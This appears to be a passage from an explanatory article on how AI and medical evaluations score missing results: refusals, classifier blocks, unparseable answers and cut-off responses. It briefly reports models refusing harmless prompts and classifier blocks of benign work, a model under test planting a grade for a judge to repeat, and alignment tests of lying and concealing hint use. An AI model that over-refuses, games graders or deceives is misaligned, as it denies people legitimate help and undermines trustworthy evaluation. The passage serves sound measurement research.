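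Differences like these make pooled results hard to interpret. Eyes On Eyecare (2025), a trade publication, describes a meta-analysis of EyeArt that found a pooled sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. The researchers warned that the studies had reported and handled ungradable images inconsistently. The English figure of 95.7% is close to the American trial's 95.5%, but their average would not have a clear meaning because the first counts unreadable images as referrals and the second covers only eyes that EyeArt could grade.

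### The case for leaving non-results out

Reviews suggest that the problem is widespread in medical testing. Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic accuracy and found that only 35% adequately reported whether any results were inconclusive. The share ranged from none to 66% across the reviews, perhaps partly because the reviewers applied the criterion differently. Stahlmann, Kellerhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test*, write that most accuracy studies either drop patients with missing test values or fill in a single substitute value, and that both approaches may bias the results.

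Exclusion is sometimes justified. In the bladder-cancer study that Shinkins and colleagues use as their example, five of 747 scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to whether the patient had cancer. The researchers excluded those five but reported how often the failures happened and why. That seems right, because the loss was under 1% and the cause was known.

Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, make a broader argument for exclusion. They returned to 26 studies of a CT scan that looks for narrowed arteries in the heart. An earlier meta-analysis of these studies had concluded that leaving out unreadable scans exaggerates accuracy, and it had recommended intention-to-diagnose instead. The choice matters a good deal:

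| How unreadable scans count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Always wrong (intention-to-diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues argue that the first row may be the accurate one. Suppose sick patients have unreadable scans more often than healthy ones, but within each group, the scans that fail are no harder to diagnose than the scans that work. The scans that work are then a fair sample of each group. Sensitivity uses only sick patients and specificity only healthy ones, so leaving out the failures biases neither, while counting every failure as an error makes both too low.

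Ma and colleagues simulated meta-analyses in which the true sensitivity was 70% and the true specificity 90%. When 10% of results were missing in both groups, excluding them gave almost exactly the true values, while intention-to-diagnose underestimated both figures by about 12% of their true value. Exclusion did bias the predictive values when the rates of missing results differed between the groups, and Ma and colleagues proposed a statistical model that corrects for this.

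Ma and colleagues built the assumption into all of their simulations, so the results show what follows if it is true, but not whether it holds for real scans. There is reason to doubt it for heart scans. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, unreadable areas occur especially where the arteries have calcium deposits, and a narrowing may well be harder to judge there than in an artery without them. There is similar reason to doubt it for the Danish photographs, because the software flagged poor images less often than good ones even though disease was about equally common in both.

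Even if the assumption is right, it rules out only the selection effect. The patients with unreadable scans were still worse off because they left without a diagnosis.

Repeating the test leaves fewer patients without a result. In the IDx-DR trial, all four photographs were usable at the first attempt for 65% of participants. The rest needed one to five more attempts, and 24% of all participants needed drops to widen their pupils. In the end, 96% of those with a reference grading had a result. In the EyeArt trial, dilation raised the share of eyes with a result from 87% to 97%. A study that counted every first failure as an error would therefore understate the system's performance in clinics that have the time and eye drops to try again.

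The same figures weaken the argument for leaving out the failures that remain after repeat attempts. Those failures can no longer be dismissed as clumsy photography, and in both trials a somewhat larger share of them came from people with the disease. Failures will also be much more common in clinics that don't use drops, and among wearers who give up after one recording, than they were in the trials. Coverage depends on the routine for repeating the test as much as on the software, so it may not carry over to a place with a different routine.

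Reporting results both with and without inconclusive answers takes little extra work. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could tell malignant from benign masses in 300 cases. The main analysis counted inconclusive answers as errors, under the intention-to-diagnose rule, and a second analysis left them out. The study did the same for an older set of diagnostic rules that doctors use, which don't fit every mass. This made the comparison fair, because neither method could gain an advantage from inconclusive results on difficult cases.

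## Prompts the model refuses or declines to answer

When screening software returns no result, the photograph is often too poor to read. A language model, however, can leave even a clear prompt unanswered. It may lack the information to answer or may refuse the request, or the company that serves it may block the prompt. The evaluator then has to decide how to count the missing answer.

### Four ways to count a refusal

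An evaluator can drop the declined prompts, count them as failures, count them as harmless, or report them separately. The effect depends on what the test measures. Suppose a model takes three hypothetical tests:

- In a quiz of 100 questions, it declines 20 and gets 60 of the other 80 right.
- In a safety test of 100 dangerous requests, it refuses 60 and gives harmful help on 10 of the other 40.
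- In a bias test with 100 prompts about each of two groups, it refuses 10 prompts about group A and 40 about group B. Nine of its 90 answers about A are biased, as are 12 of its 60 answers about B.

| Treatment of declined prompts | Quiz: right answers | Safety test: harmful responses | Bias test: biased responses (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 75% | 25% | 10%, 20% |
| Counted as failures | 60% | 70% | 19%, 52% |
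| Counted as harmless | – | 10% | 9%, 12% |
| Reported separately | 75%, with 20% declined | 25%, with 60% declined | 10%, 20%, with 10% and 40% declined |

The model's makers want it to refuse in the safety test, so it makes sense to count refusals as harmless. Dropping them would make a cautious model look more dangerous than it is. If the requests were innocent, though, the same refusals would be failures.

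Refusals are harder to score in the bias test because the model refuses prompts about group B four times as often, which is itself unequal treatment. Counting those refusals as harmless shrinks the gap in biased responses from a factor of 2 to 1.3, so the model's treatment of group B looks fairer even though it answers fewer prompts about that group.

### Refusals left out of a bias test

Researchers who test chatbots for bias often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" contains almost nothing to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek et al., 2026) examines what that step removes.

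One study used 60 prompts about American or North Korean people with a current or past mental health condition. The prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person or working with them. Three small open models (Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral) answered each prompt in two versions, giving 360 responses. Another 360 responses came from prompts that asked what action to take, for instance when someone needs housing assistance.

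A filter searched the responses for phrases such as "I cannot" and for very short replies. After some checking by hand, Kashif and colleagues counted 154 refusals, all of them from Llama 3.1:

| Prompts asked about | Refused, North Korean | Refused, American | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Actions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

In 20 refusals of North Korean prompts about actions, Llama wrote "can't" with a curved apostrophe, so the original search pattern missed them. Without a correction, those 20 would have stayed in the data as ordinary answers, and the ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

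Kashif and colleagues then scored the responses with seven instruments: two lists of biased or hurtful words, a program trained to detect toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. They did this once without the refusals and once with them put back.

Putting the refusals back mostly made the disparity look smaller. On the prompts about feelings, the Llama judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as responses about Americans without refusals, and 2.03 times as often with them. The ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78 for the Mistral judge and from 2.16 to 1.95 for Bias-Lexicon, one of the word lists.

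The Llama judge's ratio fell mostly because restoring the refusals enlarged the North Korean denominator more than the American one. The three models together gave 180 responses about each nationality, and 43 of the responses about North Koreans and 20 of those about Americans were refusals. The judge flagged few of these refusals, so restoring them added little to the numerators. If it had flagged none, its ratio would have fallen to 2.04.

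The ratio for HurtLex, the other word list, moved in the opposite direction, from 0.79 to 1.18, but only because the software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. With that entry deleted, the ratio was 0.77. The toxicity detector flagged no refusals. The two Gemma judges flagged most responses of every kind, so they barely distinguished between the groups.

The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in ten of those its explanation cited the refusal itself as the harm. But it read one response at a time, so it could not compare how often the model refused prompts about each group. Kashif and colleagues argue that a better judge would have the same problem, because the disparity appears only when the groups are compared. They want bias audits to report refusal rates for each group alongside the scores.

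The study shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. Two of the three models refused nothing, all three are small, and the prompts were meant to elicit bias, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Prompts about North Koreans may also trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than prejudice about nationality.

The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. On the prompts about feelings, 28 of the models' 160 answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of their 137 answers about North Koreans. Counting those answers as refusals too would bring the totals to 51 for North Koreans and 48 for Americans, and the disparity would almost vanish. It would be a mistake to count them, because the user still gets an answer, but a careless search pattern could easily match them.

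### Uneven and soft refusals

Other researchers have also found uneven refusals in some models but not others. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that interpret images. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rates ranged from 49% for Middle Eastern people to 65% for Asian people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

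Uneven refusals can also change the population a test describes. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 played the part of 627 women answering a survey about the stigma of abortion. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 17% of the personas. The rate was 8% for White personas but 75% for those whose race was "Other". Refusals were more common for young, less educated and more religious personas. Many of the missing answers therefore came from the groups whose experience of stigma the survey was designed to capture.

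Many refusals are also hard to recognise. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave Gemma 3 the openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean, while others gave the instruction in a dialect or in standard English. The model failed to complete the sentence in 1,743 of about 13,200 responses. Only 38 of these were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were soft refusals, such as a request for the full prompt.

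Explicit refusals were most common when the prompt stated that the user was White (15 of the 38), while soft refusals were most common when it stated that the user was Black (630 of the 1,705). An evaluator who searched only for explicit refusals would have found 2% of the failures and drawn the wrong conclusion about who was worst affected. Some soft refusals may reflect confusion, because the prompts were fragments, but confusion alone doesn't explain why the user's stated race made such a difference. Haq and Saldías also measured the quality of the completed sentences, and they acknowledge that refusals removed the most controversial prompts from Gemma's quality scores.

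A higher refusal rate isn't always worse for the group concerned. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models to write harmful content about 41 groups, using the same 800 templates for each. The models refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender than when it was American, Taoist or male, so in this test they protected the latter groups less.

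*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) warns that raw refusal rates can mislead. Some groups appear more often in a benchmark's toxic prompts and others in its harmless ones, so a difference in refusal rates between groups may only reflect the mix of prompts. The audit also found that models refused harmless prompts because they mentioned a prominent group. To tell whether a model is protecting a group or serving it poorly, an evaluator has to compare groups' refusal rates separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

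Fairness tests can even reward refusals. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues argue in *Silenced Biases* (2025) that question-and-answer benchmarks treat a refusal as a sign of fairness, which creates a false impression that a model is unbiased. They cite a finding that GPT-4 declined 98% of the questions in BBQ, a widely used test of stereotypes. When they removed the questions' option to decline, Llama 3.1 still refused 69% of the time.

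The criticism seems right for a benchmark meant to reveal a model's preferences, because a model that declines nearly every prompt reveals almost none. It's weaker when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. If a question describes two people and gives no clue which one committed a crime, "unknown" is the correct answer, and the model should get credit for it.

### Guessing and abstaining in factual tests

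A model that doesn't know a fact can guess or abstain, and the scoring rule determines which choice scores better. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The *correct given attempted* score is the share of attempted questions that the model got right, so it is a conditional score that filters out the questions on which the model abstained.

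The ranking of two leading models of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, depended on whether unanswered questions counted. Claude was correct on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. Over all questions, GPT-4o led by 38.2% to 28.9%, because Claude left 35% unanswered and GPT-4o only 1%.

Wei and colleagues combined the two measures into an F-score, their harmonic mean. It equals twice the number of correct answers, divided by the number of questions plus the number attempted. One more guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. On a long test, a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, if a model has an F-score of 40%, a guess with a 21% chance of being right raises its expected score.

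Wei and colleagues knew that the F-score encourages guessing, and suggested subtracting points for wrong answers instead. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the questions but kept an F-score as the headline result. The best model scored 55.6, so a guess with a 28% chance of being right would still have raised its score.

The "not attempted" label can also cover different behaviours. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) apply it to replies that admit ignorance, refuse to answer or are too vague to make a factual claim. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge would have to separate these three kinds of reply.

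In 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argued that models state falsehoods with confidence partly because most leaderboards rank them by accuracy, which rewards guessing. In its example, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1%. Their accuracy was almost the same, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

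People call the rate of such errors the hallucination rate, but they calculate it in different ways. The last two rows below follow from OpenAI's figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

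The 99% means that o4-mini almost never abstained when it lacked the right answer, not that nearly everything it wrote was false. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the third row, where the difference between the models is much smaller.

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the definition in the last row for its 6,000-question benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions add nothing, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions also tell the model to answer only if it is confident.

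In the original results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it was wrong on about half of all questions, which made its score negative. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%. Jackson and colleagues point out that, under this rule, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

The choice of penalty for wrong answers still affects how current models rank. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54 to Fable's 46. These figures imply that Fable answers about 22% of all questions wrongly. Carbon's score and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answers about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a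 right answer does good. Fable may be better for someone who can easily check every answer.

A higher penalty suits riskier uses. Wei and colleagues give the example of subtracting nine points for each wrong answer, so a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right.

None of these scores distinguishes a justified abstention from an unnecessary one. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) includes a measure that does, by counting an abstention as correct only if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. The evaluator therefore needs the answers that the model withheld. A model that knows nothing and always abstains would score 100% on this measure.

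### Legal research assistants

Abstention also complicates claims about AI tools for lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research assistants and classed each response as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. Incomplete responses were refusals or answers without proper support from a source. Hallucinated responses were false or cited a source for something it didn't support.

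Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on about 17% of questions, but Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% and incomplete on about 18%, while Ask Practical Law AI was incomplete on more than 60%. Without the incomplete responses, the hallucination rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 42% for Ask Practical Law AI. The third tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on 33% of all questions and was accurate on 42%, so its rate without incomplete responses is 44%.

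A lawyer who received a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI therefore had about as little reason to trust it as an answer from Westlaw's tool, even though Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was half as high. The recalculated rates exclude correct answers that lack a supporting source, as well as refusals, so they are somewhat too high for a lawyer who would accept those answers. The products have probably changed a lot since 2024, but the same calculation applies to any newer tool with a published count of non-answers.

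### Prompts blocked by a safeguard

Companies increasingly screen prompts with a separate program, called a classifier, before or while the model works on them. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable has classifiers that block many requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos has looser ones for approved users. If a classifier blocks a prompt to Fable, another Claude model can answer instead. Without this fallback, the user gets a refusal, as in most of the *EnigmaForge* puzzles.

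Independent testers have counted these blocks in different ways. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 stepped in on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and its answers counted towards Fable's score. Vals AI, another testing company, also ran Fable with a fallback but published a second set of scores that count every task with a fallback as a failure. The GPQA row below comes from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, and the rest from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026):

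| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench (software reliability) | 22.9% | 10.7% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.3% | 54.3% |

The choice of how to score refusals moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The effect is tiny for legal research, because few legal questions resemble a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

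The same SRE Bench run can support a score of 42%, 23% or 11%. Fallback models contributed to 195 of the 262 tasks, and the published percentages imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 it handled alone, or 42%. The 23% is what a customer with the fallback gets, and the 11% counts only what Fable solved by itself out of all 262 tasks. The 42% might come closest to Fable's underlying ability, but only if the blocked tasks were about as hard as the others.

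LatchBio, a biology software company, reports in *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* that Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. The refusals depended on the subject. Fable almost always refused tasks about dangerous microbes but never refused ones about zebrafish or mice. LatchBio noticed better reasoning than in the earlier Claude Opus 5 but found the difference hard to measure, because Fable had attempted fewer problems and their difficulty differed.

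Coverage also varied with the testing software. On another LatchBio benchmark, Fable refused 49.3% of the time when it ran in one program and 16.8% in another. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, so a user could lose work in addition to not getting an answer.

One way to make a fairer comparison is to score every model only on the tasks that were not blocked. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, did this for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. These scores don't show how Fable 5 would have done on the blocked tasks.

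Scores measured with safeguards on can also change when the developer adjusts the safeguards. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 after a break in availability, it added a cybersecurity classifier that blocked more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model scored 54.8% on the company's coding benchmark, roughly 10 points lower than in June.

Developers can avoid blocked prompts in their own tests by using a version of the model with fewer safeguards. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests, the company tests Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to measure underlying capability and Fable to match what the public gets. The report states which model each result describes.

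Testing a model without safeguards makes sense for assessing danger, since an attacker might get around them, but the results can be far from what customers get. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists, among the results for the previous generation, 84% to 93% for Mythos 5 on ProgramBench, a programming test whose tasks Fable's classifiers block.

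## Answers the scoring procedure cannot read

A model can answer every prompt and still lose cases to parse failures, because a program usually has to find the answer in the model's text before scoring it. The program misses some answers that would be obvious to a person.

### How a program finds the answer

Most evaluations specify how the model should present its answer. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models by the company Hugging Face, used to show each model five maths problems with solutions that ended "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scoring program searched the response for that sentence, converted the answer inside it into a mathematical expression, and compared it with the reference answer.

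Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows that each step of scoring could cause correct answers to be marked wrong. One response concluded that somebody had 5 cars and put a box around the 5, a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics. The response lacked the sentence the program searched for, so the program found no answer and marked it wrong. In other cases the program found the answer but couldn't convert "100%", or treated 0.333333 as different from 1/3.

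Many programs try a looser pattern when the strict one fails. The code for *MMLU-Pro*, a multiple-choice test with options A to J, first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. According to *ABCD* (2026), if that fails, the code takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J in the response. This fallback can record an answer that the model never gave. For example, it would record option I for the reply "I am not sure" because the word "I" is a standalone capital letter.

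A second model can also extract the answer from the response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ran a series of patterns on the response, then gave the question and response to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had to return only the answer's letter. If the model returned nothing usable, the program used the pattern's result. For open-ended questions, a judge model often skips extraction and decides whether the response agrees with the reference answer.

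### Counting failures as wrong or leaving them out

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The scoring program can't read 80 of the model's answers, and 736 of the other 920 are correct. The model scores 80% (736 of 920) if the evaluator drops the unreadable answers and 73.6% (736 of 1,000) if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

Neither figure necessarily matches the model's ability. If 60 of the 80 responses are correct when a person reads them, the model answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and 73.6% is too low. If only 10 are correct because the rest ramble or contradict themselves, the model answered 74.6% correctly, and 80% is too high. In both cases, a customer whose own software uses the same pattern gets a usable correct answer to 73.6% of the questions.

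*ABCD* uses a third convention, picking a random option when the model gives no answer. With ten options, that would add about eight correct answers in this example and raise the score to 74.4%.

Excluding responses that the parser cannot read has little effect on scores when such responses are rare. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, a manual check of 500 responses found that the parser had extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, so excluding the rest could raise the average score by at most about 1.3 points. But failure rates can vary widely between models and tests. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 98.7% of the smallest EuroLLM model's responses to a set of easy science questions, and on none of the responses from a larger model in the same family. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the failure rate was 0.3% on those questions but 25.2% on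 GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. If failures are also more common on the harder questions within a test, excluding the failed responses means the model is scored on an easier set of questions than the full test.

When the parser often fails, repairing it is more useful than choosing a convention for scoring unreadable answers. Gemma-4 scored either 100% or 0.2% on one cybersecurity task, depending on the convention. Its score became 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues used a standardized procedure in which a judge model read the answers. Another benchmark they audited also drops unreadable answers, which affected nine of the ten models. Giving those answers the worst possible mark lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 55.9 points.

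### ChatGPT on medical licensing questions

An early test of ChatGPT shows how much the convention can affect a headline result. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) used sample questions from the three exams of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE): Step 1, Step 2CK and Step 3. It started with 376 questions and removed those with images or graphs, which left 350. Two doctors independently classed each answer as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. Although people read these answers, they faced the same choice about how to treat the indeterminate ones.

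Kung and colleagues published accuracy both ways. These are the results when ChatGPT saw the questions without answer choices, and the last column follows from the other two:

| Exam | Indeterminate answers dropped | Indeterminate answers kept | Share indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 75.0% | 45.4% | 39% |
| Step 2CK | 61.5% | 54.1% | 12% |
| Step 3 | 68.8% | 61.5% | 11% |

The pass mark is roughly 60%. ChatGPT scored above it on all three exams if indeterminate answers are dropped, but only on Step 3 if they are kept. Dropping them also moves Step 1 from its worst exam to its best. When ChatGPT was given the original multiple-choice wording, its Step 1 accuracy was 55.8% with indeterminate answers dropped and 36.1% with them kept.

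The published percentages imply that ChatGPT got 188 of the open-ended questions right, assuming Step 2CK had 109 questions. (The paper prints 102, but 109 fits the total of 350 and the percentages.) Those 188 answers are 68% of the ones the doctors could class as right or wrong, 54% of the 350 questions and 50% of the original 376. The 50% is the most comparable to a human candidate's mark, since candidates have to answer the image questions too.

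Current models do far better. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 95.2% across the three exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested newer models on MedQA-USMLE, a benchmark of multiple-choice licensing questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence scored 100% on MedQA.

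The answer format still matters. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices on three medical benchmarks, the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A judge model marked the free-text answers, and a human expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked, so marking errors probably explain little of the fall. Some questions may have more than one defensible answer without the choices.

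### How a new parser changes scores and ranks

In 2023 Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard. In this test, a model reads a passage and must count, sort or calculate from it. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on other tests.

The scoring program didn't recognise a number followed by a line break, so a correct "10" didn't match the reference answer of 10. It also cut off each response at the first full stop, so 12.25 became 12, and none of the models the investigators examined got a decimal right. Good models also lost marks because they imitated the examples in the prompt and started a new passage after their answer, and the extra words up to the next full stop counted against them.

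Hugging Face rescored the saved responses using only the text before the first line break, and the DROP scores then agreed well with the models' other results. But rescoring could not restore decimals that the software had already cut off. A full fix would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

In 2025 Hugging Face replaced its maths parser and rescored 3,751 models. On average, the models got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a rise of 4.66 points. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Those for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models typically put their answers in boxes, which the old parser could not read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same.

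Users had noticed the problem earlier. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model's maths score was so low. The leaderboard's maintainers replied that the model hadn't used the required sentence, which was shown in the prompt's examples. Marking an answer wrong for this reason is fair if another program will have to read the model's answers, but it makes little sense if the score is supposed to measure mathematical ability.

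A looser parser can also misread more answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same 1,319 responses by Qwen3-8B to school maths problems. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" or an equals sign gave 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. A count of parse failures would miss these errors, since the program did extract a number.

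Parsers can also favour one model's style over another's. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching gave Gemma 3 27B 80% and Qwen3 32B 79% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Human markers also gave Gemma 80% but gave Qwen 85%. A judge model gave Gemma 80% and Qwen 84%.

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can avoid parsing by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters. Every question then gets a score, but the score may be meaningless. In Verma's test, a Qwen model got 77.2% on MMLU when it wrote out its answers. It got 21.1%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, when the software read the letter probabilities at a point where the prompt format didn't reliably place the answer. Berriche and colleagues found large differences between pattern matching and probability scoring on RedSage-Bench, and neither method consistently gave the higher score.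 Gemma-4 scored 45.7% with pattern matching and 86.6% with probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and 59.2%.

### Answers cut off by a limit

Evaluators usually limit the length of a response, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Verma varied the limit for Qwen3-8B on the same maths problems:

| Limit in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100% | 2.3% |
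| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

With a 256-token limit, the model finished only 40.8% of its responses but got 51.6% of the questions right. So in at least a tenth of all cases, the limit cut the response off after the correct answer had appeared. An evaluator who dropped every cut-off response would lose those correct answers. The responses that fit within the limit probably come from easier problems, which need fewer steps.

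It's better to raise the limit until few responses reach it. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only seven of Verma's 1,319 answers and didn't improve accuracy. It also took little extra compute, because the average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. But if a product has a strict limit, the test should use the same limit and count answers that don't fit as failures.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering need a higher token limit. With reasoning mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used every token for reasoning and never reached a final answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the parser found some correct numbers in the reasoning.

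A token limit can even stop the model from running. SecEval, one of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, allows five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters. A few happened to match the correct answers, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

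Time-outs raise a similar question about what caused the delay. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of healthcare benchmarks, counts tasks that time out as failures, along with runs that are still invalid after retries. That is reasonable if the model got stuck, but unfair if the evaluator's connection was slow. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for Inspect, describes an optional limit on working time, which excludes most waiting, such as the wait before retrying a request that the provider rejected.

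### What Inspect does by default

Inspect's distinction between failures of the model and failures of the testing equipment extends to limits and software errors:

| What went wrong | Default treatment |
|---|---|
| The model's answer doesn't match the required pattern | Counts as incorrect |
| The model reaches a time or token limit set for the task | Inspect scores whatever is there, nearly always as incorrect |
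| The scoring software produces an error | The run stops; if the evaluator allows it to continue, the case is left out |
| The judge model's verdict is unreadable | The case is left out |

In the documentation's example, a run has one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50%. Counting the last two cases as wrong would give 25%.

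According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, Inspect by default instructs the judge to end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect, and reads only the last grade in the reply. This makes it harder for the model under test to plant a grade in its answer that the judge then repeats. If Inspect can't find a grade, it doesn't prompt the judge again. If an evaluator uses a panel of judges, more than half of the whole panel must agree, so a case drops out when one of three judges gives an unreadable verdict and the other two disagree.

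Leaving out answers that the judge fails to grade is sensible if the failures are unrelated to the answers, but a judge could have more trouble with long or confused responses. The risk is greater if the evaluator doesn't choose a judge, because Inspect then has the model under test grade its own answers. If that model often fails to produce a readable grade, many of its answers would be left out of the score. Evaluators can recover many of these cases by running the judge again on the saved responses.

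Inspect records how many cases it scored and how many it couldn't, but these counts can miss failures when the evaluator runs each question several times. By default, Inspect averages only the readable results. If a model answers a question correctly in one run and the judge's verdict is unreadable in another, the question gets full marks and counts as scored, and the missing verdict appears only in the records of the individual runs.

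## Alignment tests that score only qualifying responses

Some tests of *alignment*, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, look for behaviour that is only possible under certain conditions, so a complete, readable response can still be left out of the model's score. A model can disclose that it used a hint only if it used it. It can lie only if it holds a belief to contradict, and abandon a correct answer only if it first gave one.

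As with refusals in bias tests, the model's behaviour determines which cases count, so two models that receive identical prompts are scored on different sets. If a model ignored a hint, it had nothing to disclose, so no further work could produce a disclosure score for that prompt, whereas a later biopsy could still supply a patient's missing diagnosis. A figure that covers every prompt has to measure something else, such as how often the model used a hint without mentioning it.

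### Tests of whether models disclose hints

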